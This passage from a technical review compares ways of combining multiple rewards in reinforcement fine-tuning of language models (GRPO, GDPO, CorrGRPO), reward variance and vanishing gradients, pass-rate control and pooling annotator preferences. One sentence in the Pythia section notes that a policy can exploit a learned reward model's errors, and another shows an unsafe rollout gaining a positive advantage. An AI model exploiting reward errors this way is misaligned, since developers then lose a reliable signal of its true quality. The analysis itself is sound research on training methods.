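| 1 and 1, different criteria | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO restores the distinction between a gap of 1 and a gap of 2, which division removed. But it still can't distinguish two rollouts that each pass a different criterion, because it adds each rollout's normalized rewards. One rollout gets +0.71 for the first reward and −0.71 for the second, the other gets the reverse, and both sums are zero.

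GDPO does not always separate such cases, even with three rollouts, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. They give the rewards $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$, for which every total is 1 and every GRPO advantage is zero, and say that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the GDPO advantages are also zero. Standardised as in the table, $r_1$ becomes (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and $r_2$ becomes (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which sum to zero for every rollout. The same happens in a group of any size if every rollout passes exactly one of two criteria.

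With more criteria, GDPO can separate rollouts that have equal totals. Take four rollouts that each pass one of three criteria, using the standard deviation that divides by $G$:

| Rollout | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.155 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.155 |

GDPO scores rollouts 3 and 4 higher because each passed a criterion that only one rollout in four passed, whereas half the group passed criterion 1. Rollouts 3 and 4 still get the same score, although they passed different criteria.

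The preference for rarer successes follows from the formula. If a share $p$ of the group passes a criterion, the difference in advantage between passing and failing it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 2 when half the group passes and 2.31 when a quarter does. Within a group, GDPO therefore still computes a weighted sum of the rewards, but each weight depends on how much that reward varies across the current rollouts. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, given the same competing rollouts, GRPO assigns the same advantage to any two sets of scores with the same total, while GDPO can assign them different advantages. GDPO has other ties, and it still ties rollouts B and C because the policy passed the correctness and format checks equally often in that group.

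If 90% of the group had the right format and half had the right answer, GDPO would score a wrong, well-formatted answer above a correct, badly formatted one, which many developers would not want. The correct answer would score 1 − 3 = −2, and the wrong one would score −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. GRPO without weights treats the two errors as equally serious, while GDPO treats the rarer error as more serious, whatever its practical importance.

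That can help with safety, where violations are rare. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for caregivers, points out that standardising gives a reward with little variance a large influence on the update. It also notes that a rollout that violates safety, one of its five rewards, can still have a positive total. For example, if only one rollout in a group of ten breaks the safety rule, its standardised safety score is −3. If it also passes four other criteria, each passed by half the group, it gains 4 points and ends at +1, so the update makes the unsafe response more likely.

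*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) explains another distortion: positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence on GDPO's sum. The covariance of that sum with reward $k$ is $\sum_j w_j \rho_{jk}$, where $w_j$ is the weight of reward $j$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is its correlation with reward $k$. Suppose there are three rewards, each with weight 1, and two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but none with the third. The covariance is then 1.9 for each of the correlated rewards and 1 for the third. GDPO would therefore still count a requirement several times if a rubric included several versions of it.

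### GDPO in training

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its parameters. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. Each rollout received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 that depended on how closely its calls matched the reference. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

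| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO by 2.6 percentage points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to GDPO making finer distinctions. They counted the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and found that GDPO can produce more, with the gap growing as the number of rollouts or rewards increases.

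A control experiment in the same paper makes that explanation doubtful. GRPO without division produces more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO, yet the model trained with it never learned the format. Average accuracy fell by less than a point, so it barely reflects this failure.

The different scales of the two rewards may explain the result. When four rollouts have equally good tool calls and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales the format difference up to full size. Without division by the standard deviation, a format gap of 1 stays small beside correctness gaps of up to 6. GDPO goes further and puts both rewards on the same scale in every group where they vary. Its advantage over GRPO could therefore come from balancing the rewards better, with finer distinctions playing little part. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would help separate the two explanations.

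The mathematics experiment avoids the difference in range, because both rewards are 0 or 1. One checks the final answer and the other checks that the response is no longer than 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per question. These are the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest of their five benchmarks:

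| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, 71% to 92% of responses were too long. Both methods almost eliminated these but lost accuracy, GDPO less than GRPO. The exam has only 30 questions, so even the largest difference, 6.3 points, amounts to about two questions. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one.

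On the 1.5B model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full score on length, the easier reward, within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, while GRPO's correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps. On the 7B model, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect, and only 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

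Changing the reward itself gave a clearer result. A response now earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct, which raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Both gains are larger than the 2.9 points from replacing GRPO with GDPO under the original reward. However, more responses were too long than under the original reward (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO).

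Conditioning one reward on another, often called gating, deliberately removes a distinction. If the 17 × 24 example gave the format reward only for correct answers, the totals for rollouts A to D would be 2, 1, 0 and 0. Wrong answers would tie regardless of format, but B would now score higher than C. The gated reward and the plain sum each merge two of the four profiles, so both have an entropy of 1.5 bits, even though only the gated reward separates correct answers from wrong ones.

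In a third experiment, on programming, GDPO improved pass rates less with three rewards than with two, contrary to what the count of distinct advantages would suggest. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on the share of tests passed plus a length reward conditioned on passing all of them, then repeated the training with a third reward for code that ran without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With three, the differences ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points, and GDPO's benefit was instead in the secondary requirements. It produced fewer overlong responses, and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2 points lower.

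Ye and colleagues report a much larger effect in image captioning. They trained a 3B vision-language model with rewards for precision (the share of a caption's statements that are true and describe something one could point to), recall (how much of a reference caption it covers) and linguistic quality. When they standardised each reward separately, training raised the model's score on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. When they summed the rewards before standardising, the score fell from 43.3 to 38.0, and the captions were less than half as long as with separate standardisation.

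The balance between the rewards is again a more likely explanation than exact ties. Ties can't be the main reason because these rewards are continuous, so two captions will rarely have equal totals. A short caption can raise precision but lower recall, so the result depends heavily on how much influence each reward has. *Two is better than one* (2026) also attributes a benefit of separate standardisation to this kind of imbalance, since the higher-variance reward tends to dominate a plain sum.

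Equal influence isn't always desirable, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness. It attributes two of the failures to diluted correctness signals and recommends giving auxiliary rewards only for correct answers. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one variant was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. But it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a rare formatting error was penalized more than a wrong answer.

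### Covariance, and a comparison on code

Hu and colleagues start from the formula for the variance of a sum. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of component reward $R_j$ within a group, then

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k R_k\Big) = \sum_j\sum_k \text{Cov}(R_j, R_k) = \sum_j\sum_k \sigma_j\,\sigma_k\,\rho_{jk}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, so for a given lead over the group's average, a rollout gets a smaller advantage when the rewards are positively correlated and a larger one when they conflict. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because agreement between overlapping rewards is partly redundant. They object that rewards with a large scale dominate the calculation. In one of their examples, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but a third, nearly unrelated reward accounts for 91% of the total variance.

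Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the sum of the rewards but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k \rho_{jk}}}$$

All rollouts in a group share the denominator, so CorrGRPO multiplies the group's GRPO advantages by one positive number, and rollouts with equal summed rewards still get equal advantages. In the two-rollout example, CorrGRPO also gives the same advantages whether the totals differ by 1 or by 2. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, the denominator is 1, and the advantages are ±0.5. For totals of 0 and 2, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, the denominator is 2, and the advantages are again ±0.5.

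Hu and colleagues compared all three methods on programming. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 LeetCode problems, with eight rollouts per problem and seven weighted rewards. The rewards included the four nested checks, structural similarity to a reference program, and speed. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
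|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GRPO and GDPO score within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models. On the largest, GDPO leads by 1.6 points, partly because it solves one more of the 228 problems in the LeetCode test set and three more of the 175 in LiveCodeBench. The table gives only one result for each model and method and doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so a difference of this size could be chance.

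This is evidence against the claim that GDPO is generally better, but weaker evidence about whether lost distinctions matter, because this task had few for GDPO to recover. Summing the four nested checks loses no information, and the structural similarity score varies continuously, so few rollouts with valid code would tie on the total. A fairer test would use many independent pass/fail criteria of similar importance, as in the ten-criterion rubric.

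CorrGRPO changes how much each group contributes to the update and makes the advantages smaller overall, but it makes no finer distinctions within a group, so these can't explain its lead of 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. No reward in this experiment has a weight above 0.6, so each reward's standard deviation in a group of eight is at most 0.32. Unless some rewards are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are less than a third the size of GRPO's, while the KL penalty keeps its original strength. Part of the improvement might come from the KL penalty being stronger relative to the advantages, which a GRPO run with a stronger KL penalty could test.

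Policy entropy fell more slowly under CorrGRPO than under GRPO in several settings, and Hu and colleagues offer this as a reason for CorrGRPO's better results. Smaller advantages could also explain the slower fall, since a policy that stays closer to its reference model would usually keep more of its original entropy, even if the feedback contained no additional information.

Combining the methods did not help. When Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator in GDPO's final batch step with a correlation-based one, the 7B model's average fell from 48.88 to 48.21. CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 2.7 points in a separate tool-calling test with three models, but the test did not include GDPO.

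### Entropy that comes from noise

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found evidence that some of the information in a rubric's verdicts isn't worth keeping, whereas the calculations so far have treated all of it as worth keeping. They had Llama3-70B rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings across the dataset and how often the response people preferred got the higher rating.

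Rules with higher rating entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on a second, and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues suggest that a rule with evenly spread ratings behaves much like random guessing. They therefore give rule $k$, whose ratings have entropy $H_k$, a weight of

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

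With Li and colleagues' default of $\tau = 2$, each extra unit of entropy reduces a rule's weight by 39%. A reward model with these weights ranked 88.5% of response pairs correctly on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. With a different base model, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%. These tests measure how well the reward model ranks responses, and Li and colleagues did not train a policy using the new weights.

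The correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten rules, all about safety and all rated by models from the same family. It also can't be a general law, because a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, although it can't rank anything. A judge who spreads ratings evenly from 1 to 10 has high entropy but might still order the responses perfectly. Li and colleagues prove that a "maximally entropic" rule gets almost no weight when the weights are learned from preferences, but they define such a rule as one that does not rate better responses higher than worse ones. The proof therefore assumes that the rule is uninformative instead of deriving this from its entropy.

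Their entropy also differs from the signal entropy of a group because it describes one rule's ratings over many prompts, so it includes differences between prompts that GRPO never uses. Still, the finding is evidence against treating more entropy in the feedback as better in itself. Even a judge that decided each criterion of the ten-criterion rubric by coin toss would produce the full 10 bits.

GDPO is especially sensitive to noise because it enlarges rare differences whether or not they are real. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group meet a criterion, but the judge wrongly fails 1% of responses. In about 15% of such groups, at least one rollout gets a false failure. If exactly one does, GDPO gives it an advantage of −3.87 on that criterion and gives the others +0.26. If half the group passes each of nine other independent criteria, the mistake lowers the rollout's final advantage by about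 1.3, roughly twice as much as under GRPO.

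## Does a low-variance reward teach less?

If every likely response to a prompt earns nearly the same reward, the expected policy gradient for that prompt is close to zero, so training barely changes how the policy answers it. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a policy learns less from a compressed signal. How far it applies to merged rewards depends on why the variance is low and how the training algorithm scales advantages.

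### Why the gradient vanishes

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved the result. Write $V(x)$ for the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Each response pushes the parameters in proportion to the distance between its reward and the average. If all the likely responses score close to the average, every push is small, and so is their sum. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem limits the length of the gradient to

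$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\text{std}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to a change in its parameters. The expected reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient vanishes for a prompt that the policy always fails just as it does for one that the policy always solves.

The one-parameter policy that chooses the right answer over a wrong one with probability $p$ has an expected gradient of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller when the policy still has almost everything to learn. Supervised training on the right answer has a gradient of $1 - p$, which grows as $p$ falls and is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$.

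To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no spread in reward, although the average reward on them was far from the maximum. Reinforcement learning improved these prompts less than others. The optimizer Adam didn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for the whole batch, which leaves the low-variance prompts contributing just as little relative to the rest. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for policy entropy didn't solve it either. A short phase of supervised training worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

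### A minimum training time

In 2025, Razin and colleagues turned the limit on the gradient into a limit on speed. They assumed very small steps and exact gradients. The time $t_\gamma$ that the expected reward on a prompt needs to rise by $\gamma$ then satisfies

$$t_\gamma \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is taken under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the response length, the KL penalty and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. The bound holds for the reward used in training and for any other measure of quality. When the variance is low, the initial gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives of the objective. The proof relies on both, because with only a small initial gradient, the gradient could still grow quickly once training began.

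Because of the cube root, the minimum time rises only tenfold when variance falls by a factor of 1,000. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, the proof gives a stronger exponent of −1/2. On HealthBench, the merged reward had about 55% of the classes' average variance, which would raise the minimum time by 22% under the cube-root bound and 35% under the stronger one. Actual training time could rise by more or not at all, because these are only lower bounds.

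Variance is separate from accuracy, the share of response pairs a reward model ranks correctly. A reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all likely responses almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can raise the true quality of responses arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that training can raise quality quickly even with a model that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly, provided it gives one very good response a much higher reward than the rest.

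### Training Pythia on seven rewards

The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. In place of human judgement, they used ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores on several objectives, as the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself ("on-policy") and how many from the public dataset UltraFeedback. For a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model, they multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This kept the ranking of responses to each of those prompts but nearly removed the differences between their rewards.

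They normalized each reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Each reward variance below is therefore roughly the share of that reward's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
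| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and it can fall as the policy exploits their errors. Policies trained on accurate reward models also typically drifted less from the initial policy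 to reach a given true reward.

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the rise in the training reward after one epoch, and 0.834 with the rise in the true reward. The first correlation partly reflects the units. If training improves a policy's average response by one within-prompt standard deviation of the reward, the reward rises by 0.79 on the common scale when its variance is 0.630, but by only 0.56 when its variance is 0.314, even if the policy learned equally fast from both.

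The correlation with the true reward avoids this problem because every policy is scored by the same measure. But it is based on six data points, and it was weaker when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller model. The predictor in the last column is the average of reward variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance with accuracy, and true reward |
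|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The researchers attribute the weaker correlations in the last experiment to the similar variances of the five learned reward models, which were all between 0.685 and 0.755. Overall, variance predicts fairly well how fast a policy raises the reward it trains on, but predicting real improvement usually requires knowing the reward model's accuracy as well.

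They also trained policies with four publicly available reward models, using both RLOO and GRPO. These are the GRPO results for Pythia-1B, averaged over three runs:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Rise in training reward | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.229 | 0.067 |
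| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.477 | 0.080 |

In the GRPO runs, the reward model with the lowest variance of the four produced the largest rise in the true reward. On two Llama models, the rises were too close together to rank the reward models. These runs therefore don't show that a higher-variance reward produces a better policy, although four reward models with fairly similar variances are a weak test.

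None of these experiments compared a merged reward with its own components. The paper's only remark about combining rewards is that using several reward models could make a flat objective less likely. Razin and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the results from ARBOR, where adding rubric scores separated some rollouts that had received the same outcome reward.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

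GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinking of those rewards. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. The shrunken version of ArmoRM would therefore have given almost the same advantages as ArmoRM. The GRPO runs did not include the shrunken version, so the most striking result of the Pythia experiment is evidence only about algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

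However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges errors as much as real differences. Suppose the true quality of the responses in a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's random error has one of 0.02. The reward variance is 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005, and 80% of it is noise. GRPO scales the advantages up to a variance of 1 without changing that share. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the better of two responses gets the higher advantage only 65% of the time. With true differences ten times as large and the same error, the advantages are the same size, but noise makes up only 4% of the variance and the ranking is right 94% of the time.

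Random errors have no consistent direction, so they cancel out over many rollouts, but they make each update noisier. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the rewards by a constant would amplify the noise in the gradient estimate, and doing so did not change their results in preliminary experiments.

Merging scores can ease or worsen the noise problem, depending on where the errors arise. Averaging helps if the criteria are positively correlated and the judge's errors on them are independent. But if the error enters after the scores are combined, such as from coarse rounding of the total, averaging shrinks the true differences but not the error. This is a reason to filter prompts by signal-to-noise ratio instead of variance alone.

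Without division, a group's influence depends on its spread. In the example, the advantages in the second group would be about 4.6 times as large as those in the noisy one, so the policy would learn mostly from the cleaner group. Shrinking all rewards equally would still reduce the gradient, but Adam would largely compensate by rescaling the update. Neither Adam nor a higher learning rate corrects uneven shrinking, which can happen when prompts have rubrics of different lengths. By the formula for the variance of an average, averaging fifty criteria with a correlation of 0.3 keeps 31% of a single score's variance, while averaging two keeps 65%. If single scores varied equally on both prompts, the advantages for the prompt with the longer rubric would be about 30% smaller, regardless of how important that prompt was.

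The KL penalty can also turn a smaller reward into a different final policy. Without division, and with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 88%. If merging halves the reward difference, that probability falls to 73%. The weaker reward leaves the policy closer to the reference model and, in this case, more varied. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which preserves the balance between reward and penalty when all reward differences shrink equally. In a very noisy group, however, this division also scales advantages that are mostly error to full size, while the penalty's strength stays the same.

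The KL penalty does not prevent a small gradient at the start of training. With the penalty included, the gradient bound depends on the variance of $r(x,y) - \lambda \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. At first the policy and the reference model are the same, so the logarithm is zero for every response and only the reward contributes to the variance. Later the penalty also adds variance, but its effect is to pull the policy back toward the reference model.

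### Pass/fail rewards

Low variance can come from small differences or from rare ones, and division fixes only the first. With a pass/fail reward, the gap between success and failure is always 1, and the variance is low because nearly all rollouts have the same result. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the reward's variance is $p(1-p)$ and its signal entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

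A group of $N$ rollouts is uniform, and so gives every rollout an advantage of zero, with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. For groups of eight:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Signal entropy | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 bit | 0.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 0.81 bits | 10% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 0.08 bits | 92% |

For a single pass/fail reward, variance and signal entropy rise and fall together, but they need not when a reward combines several criteria. Merging criteria can lower the variance without producing more uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward. Suppose a rubric has ten independent criteria, each with a 90% pass rate, and each group has eight responses. Training on one criterion would leave 43% of groups uniform. The average of all ten has a tenth of the variance, but fewer than 0.1% of groups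 would be uniform. Under GRPO, the merged reward would therefore give far more groups a non-zero update despite its lower variance.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that a pass/fail reward is most informative when half the rollouts pass, because this maximises signal entropy, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures, the average squared advantage, and the number of success-failure pairs. The last two reasons are equivalent, since a group of $N$ rollouts with $k$ successes has $k(N-k)$ such pairs, and the average squared advantage in their setup is that number divided by $(N-1)^2$.

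That third reason also depends on the paper's choice not to divide advantages by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 0.33 with four successes and 0.14 with one. Dividing, as GRPO does, would make both averages 1 and give the lone success an advantage of 2.65. The other three reasons don't depend on the division.

Prefix Sampling changes where a rollout starts to bring its chance of success closer to 50%. If one or two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the method replays the beginning of a successful one and lets the policy continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the beginning of a failed one, and the policy has to recover from it. A controller lengthens or shortens the replayed part according to recent pass rates. The policy trains only on the tokens it adds, and the method discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all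 fail.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the same GRPO-based recipe without replay. They trained two models on software tasks and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. They trained two other models on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2025. "Steps" is how many training steps each method took to reach the best score of the run without replay, or to come within evaluation noise of it.

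| Model | Test | Best score, ordinary | Best score, replay | Steps, ordinary | Steps, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | SWE-bench Verified | 27.4% | 29.5% | 300 | 170 |
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 42.2% | 410 | 290 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.2% | 230 | 140 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 260 | 190 |

Replay needed 27% to 43% fewer steps but raised the best score on only one of the four models. This fits a theory about how fast models learn better than one about how well they perform in the end. Each score is an average of eight evaluations of the same checkpoint, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

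An experiment on the 4B model separated the parts of the method. It measured the step at which the training score peaked:

| Method | Peak step | Non-uniform groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 211 | 66.0 |
| Replay for hard prompts only | 186 | 71.9 |
| Replay of a fixed half of the rollout | 131 | 85.1 |
| Full method | 110 | 80.2 |

The fixed version had the most usable groups but peaked 21 steps later than the full method. Its pass rates were further from the target, averaging 36% on the hardest prompts it replayed and 65% on the easiest, while the full method's averages were between 46% and 52%. This suggests that balance within the groups matters as well as their number, although the difference in peak timing comes from single runs and could be chance.

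Replay also gives the policy practice at finishing work that has begun well and repairing work that has begun badly. Either skill could speed up training regardless of the reward variance, so the experiment supports the value of balanced groups but does not separate their effect from the effect of this practice.

### When lower variance helps

In *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), averaging rewards reduced their variance and improved the results of language models trained on four conversational games: Twenty Questions, Guess My City, negotiation and bargaining. Each game gives a reward only at the end, and every earlier move receives a discounted share of it. A good question in a lost game therefore gets a lower reward than a poor question in a won game.

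ARIA groups moves by meaning. It converts each move and observation into a numerical representation, clusters similar ones, and gives each move the average reward of all moves whose history and intention fall in the same clusters. It keeps splitting clusters until further splits would hardly change the rewards. Yang and colleagues report that ARIA improved results by an average of 9.95% across the four games and outperformed the offline and online methods they compared it with.

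Reward variance can fall without any loss of useful signal. Suppose a policy uses two opening questions equally often, and wins 60% of games that begin with the first and 40% of those that begin with the second. The individual rewards are 0 or 1 and have a variance of 0.25. If each game instead receives the average reward for its opening question, the rewards become 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. Averaging removes the effect of everything that happened later in each game, which cuts the variance by 96% but preserves the full difference between the questions.

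Yang and colleagues prove that averaging within clusters cannot increase the variance of the advantages. They also state that it lowers gradient variance, but this requires a further condition. For example, suppose a policy chooses one move 10% of the time, with a reward of 0, and another 90% of the time, with a reward of 1. If both moves fall into one cluster, each gets the average reward of 0.9. When the log-odds is the only parameter, this averaging raises the gradient variance from 0.0009 to 0.073. The expected gradient becomes zero because the rewards no longer favour either move. Their limit on the bias from clustering therefore assumes that moves in the same cluster have nearly the same rewards and consequences.

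ARIA averages one reward over many similar moves, which mostly removes luck if the moves are clustered well. A rubric score averages many criteria for one response, which can remove judging errors but can also erase real differences between responses. In the Pythia experiment, each reward model gave each response a fixed score, so none of the variance came from luck in later events, and shrinking it weakened the only signal the policy had.

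## What is lost when many people's judgements become one preference?

Developers merge judgements across people as well as across criteria. When several annotators compare the same two responses and disagree, developers must turn their answers into training data for one reward model. They do this before training the policy, so keeping criteria separate later can't undo it. The third kind of nuance, preserving several legitimate answers, is most at risk.

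### Pooling a 60/40 split

Suppose ten people compare two replies to a request for a drink suggestion. Six prefer the reply that suggests tea, and four prefer the one that suggests coffee. A *majority vote* turns this into one label, which shows that more people preferred the tea reply but not how many.

The developer can instead keep all ten labels and fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, the logistic formula that reward models use to turn the gap between two rewards into a probability of preference. The best fit makes that probability equal to the observed 60%, so

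$$r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{coffee}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

The reward gap preserves the split, but the policy may not. Under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy's odds of tea over coffee are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.405/\lambda}$, or $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the policy suggests tea this often:

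| People who prefer tea | Reward gap | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

If six of ten people prefer tea, a majority vote records only that tea won. Fitting the model to that label then widens the gap between the two options' scores as far as the model allows, just as it would if all ten people had agreed.

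Majority votes can still partly reflect the split across many similar pairs. If 60% of the population prefers tea and a new panel of three people judges each pair, tea wins the majority in 65% of panels. With panels of five it wins in 68%, and with panels of 101 in about 98%. Larger panels measure the split more accurately, but more of it is lost when only the majority vote is kept.

Fitting all the labels loses information too. The gap is 0.405 whether six people in ten are devoted to tea and four to coffee, or all ten lean slightly toward tea. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a proof that identifying the types of annotator behind the labels requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

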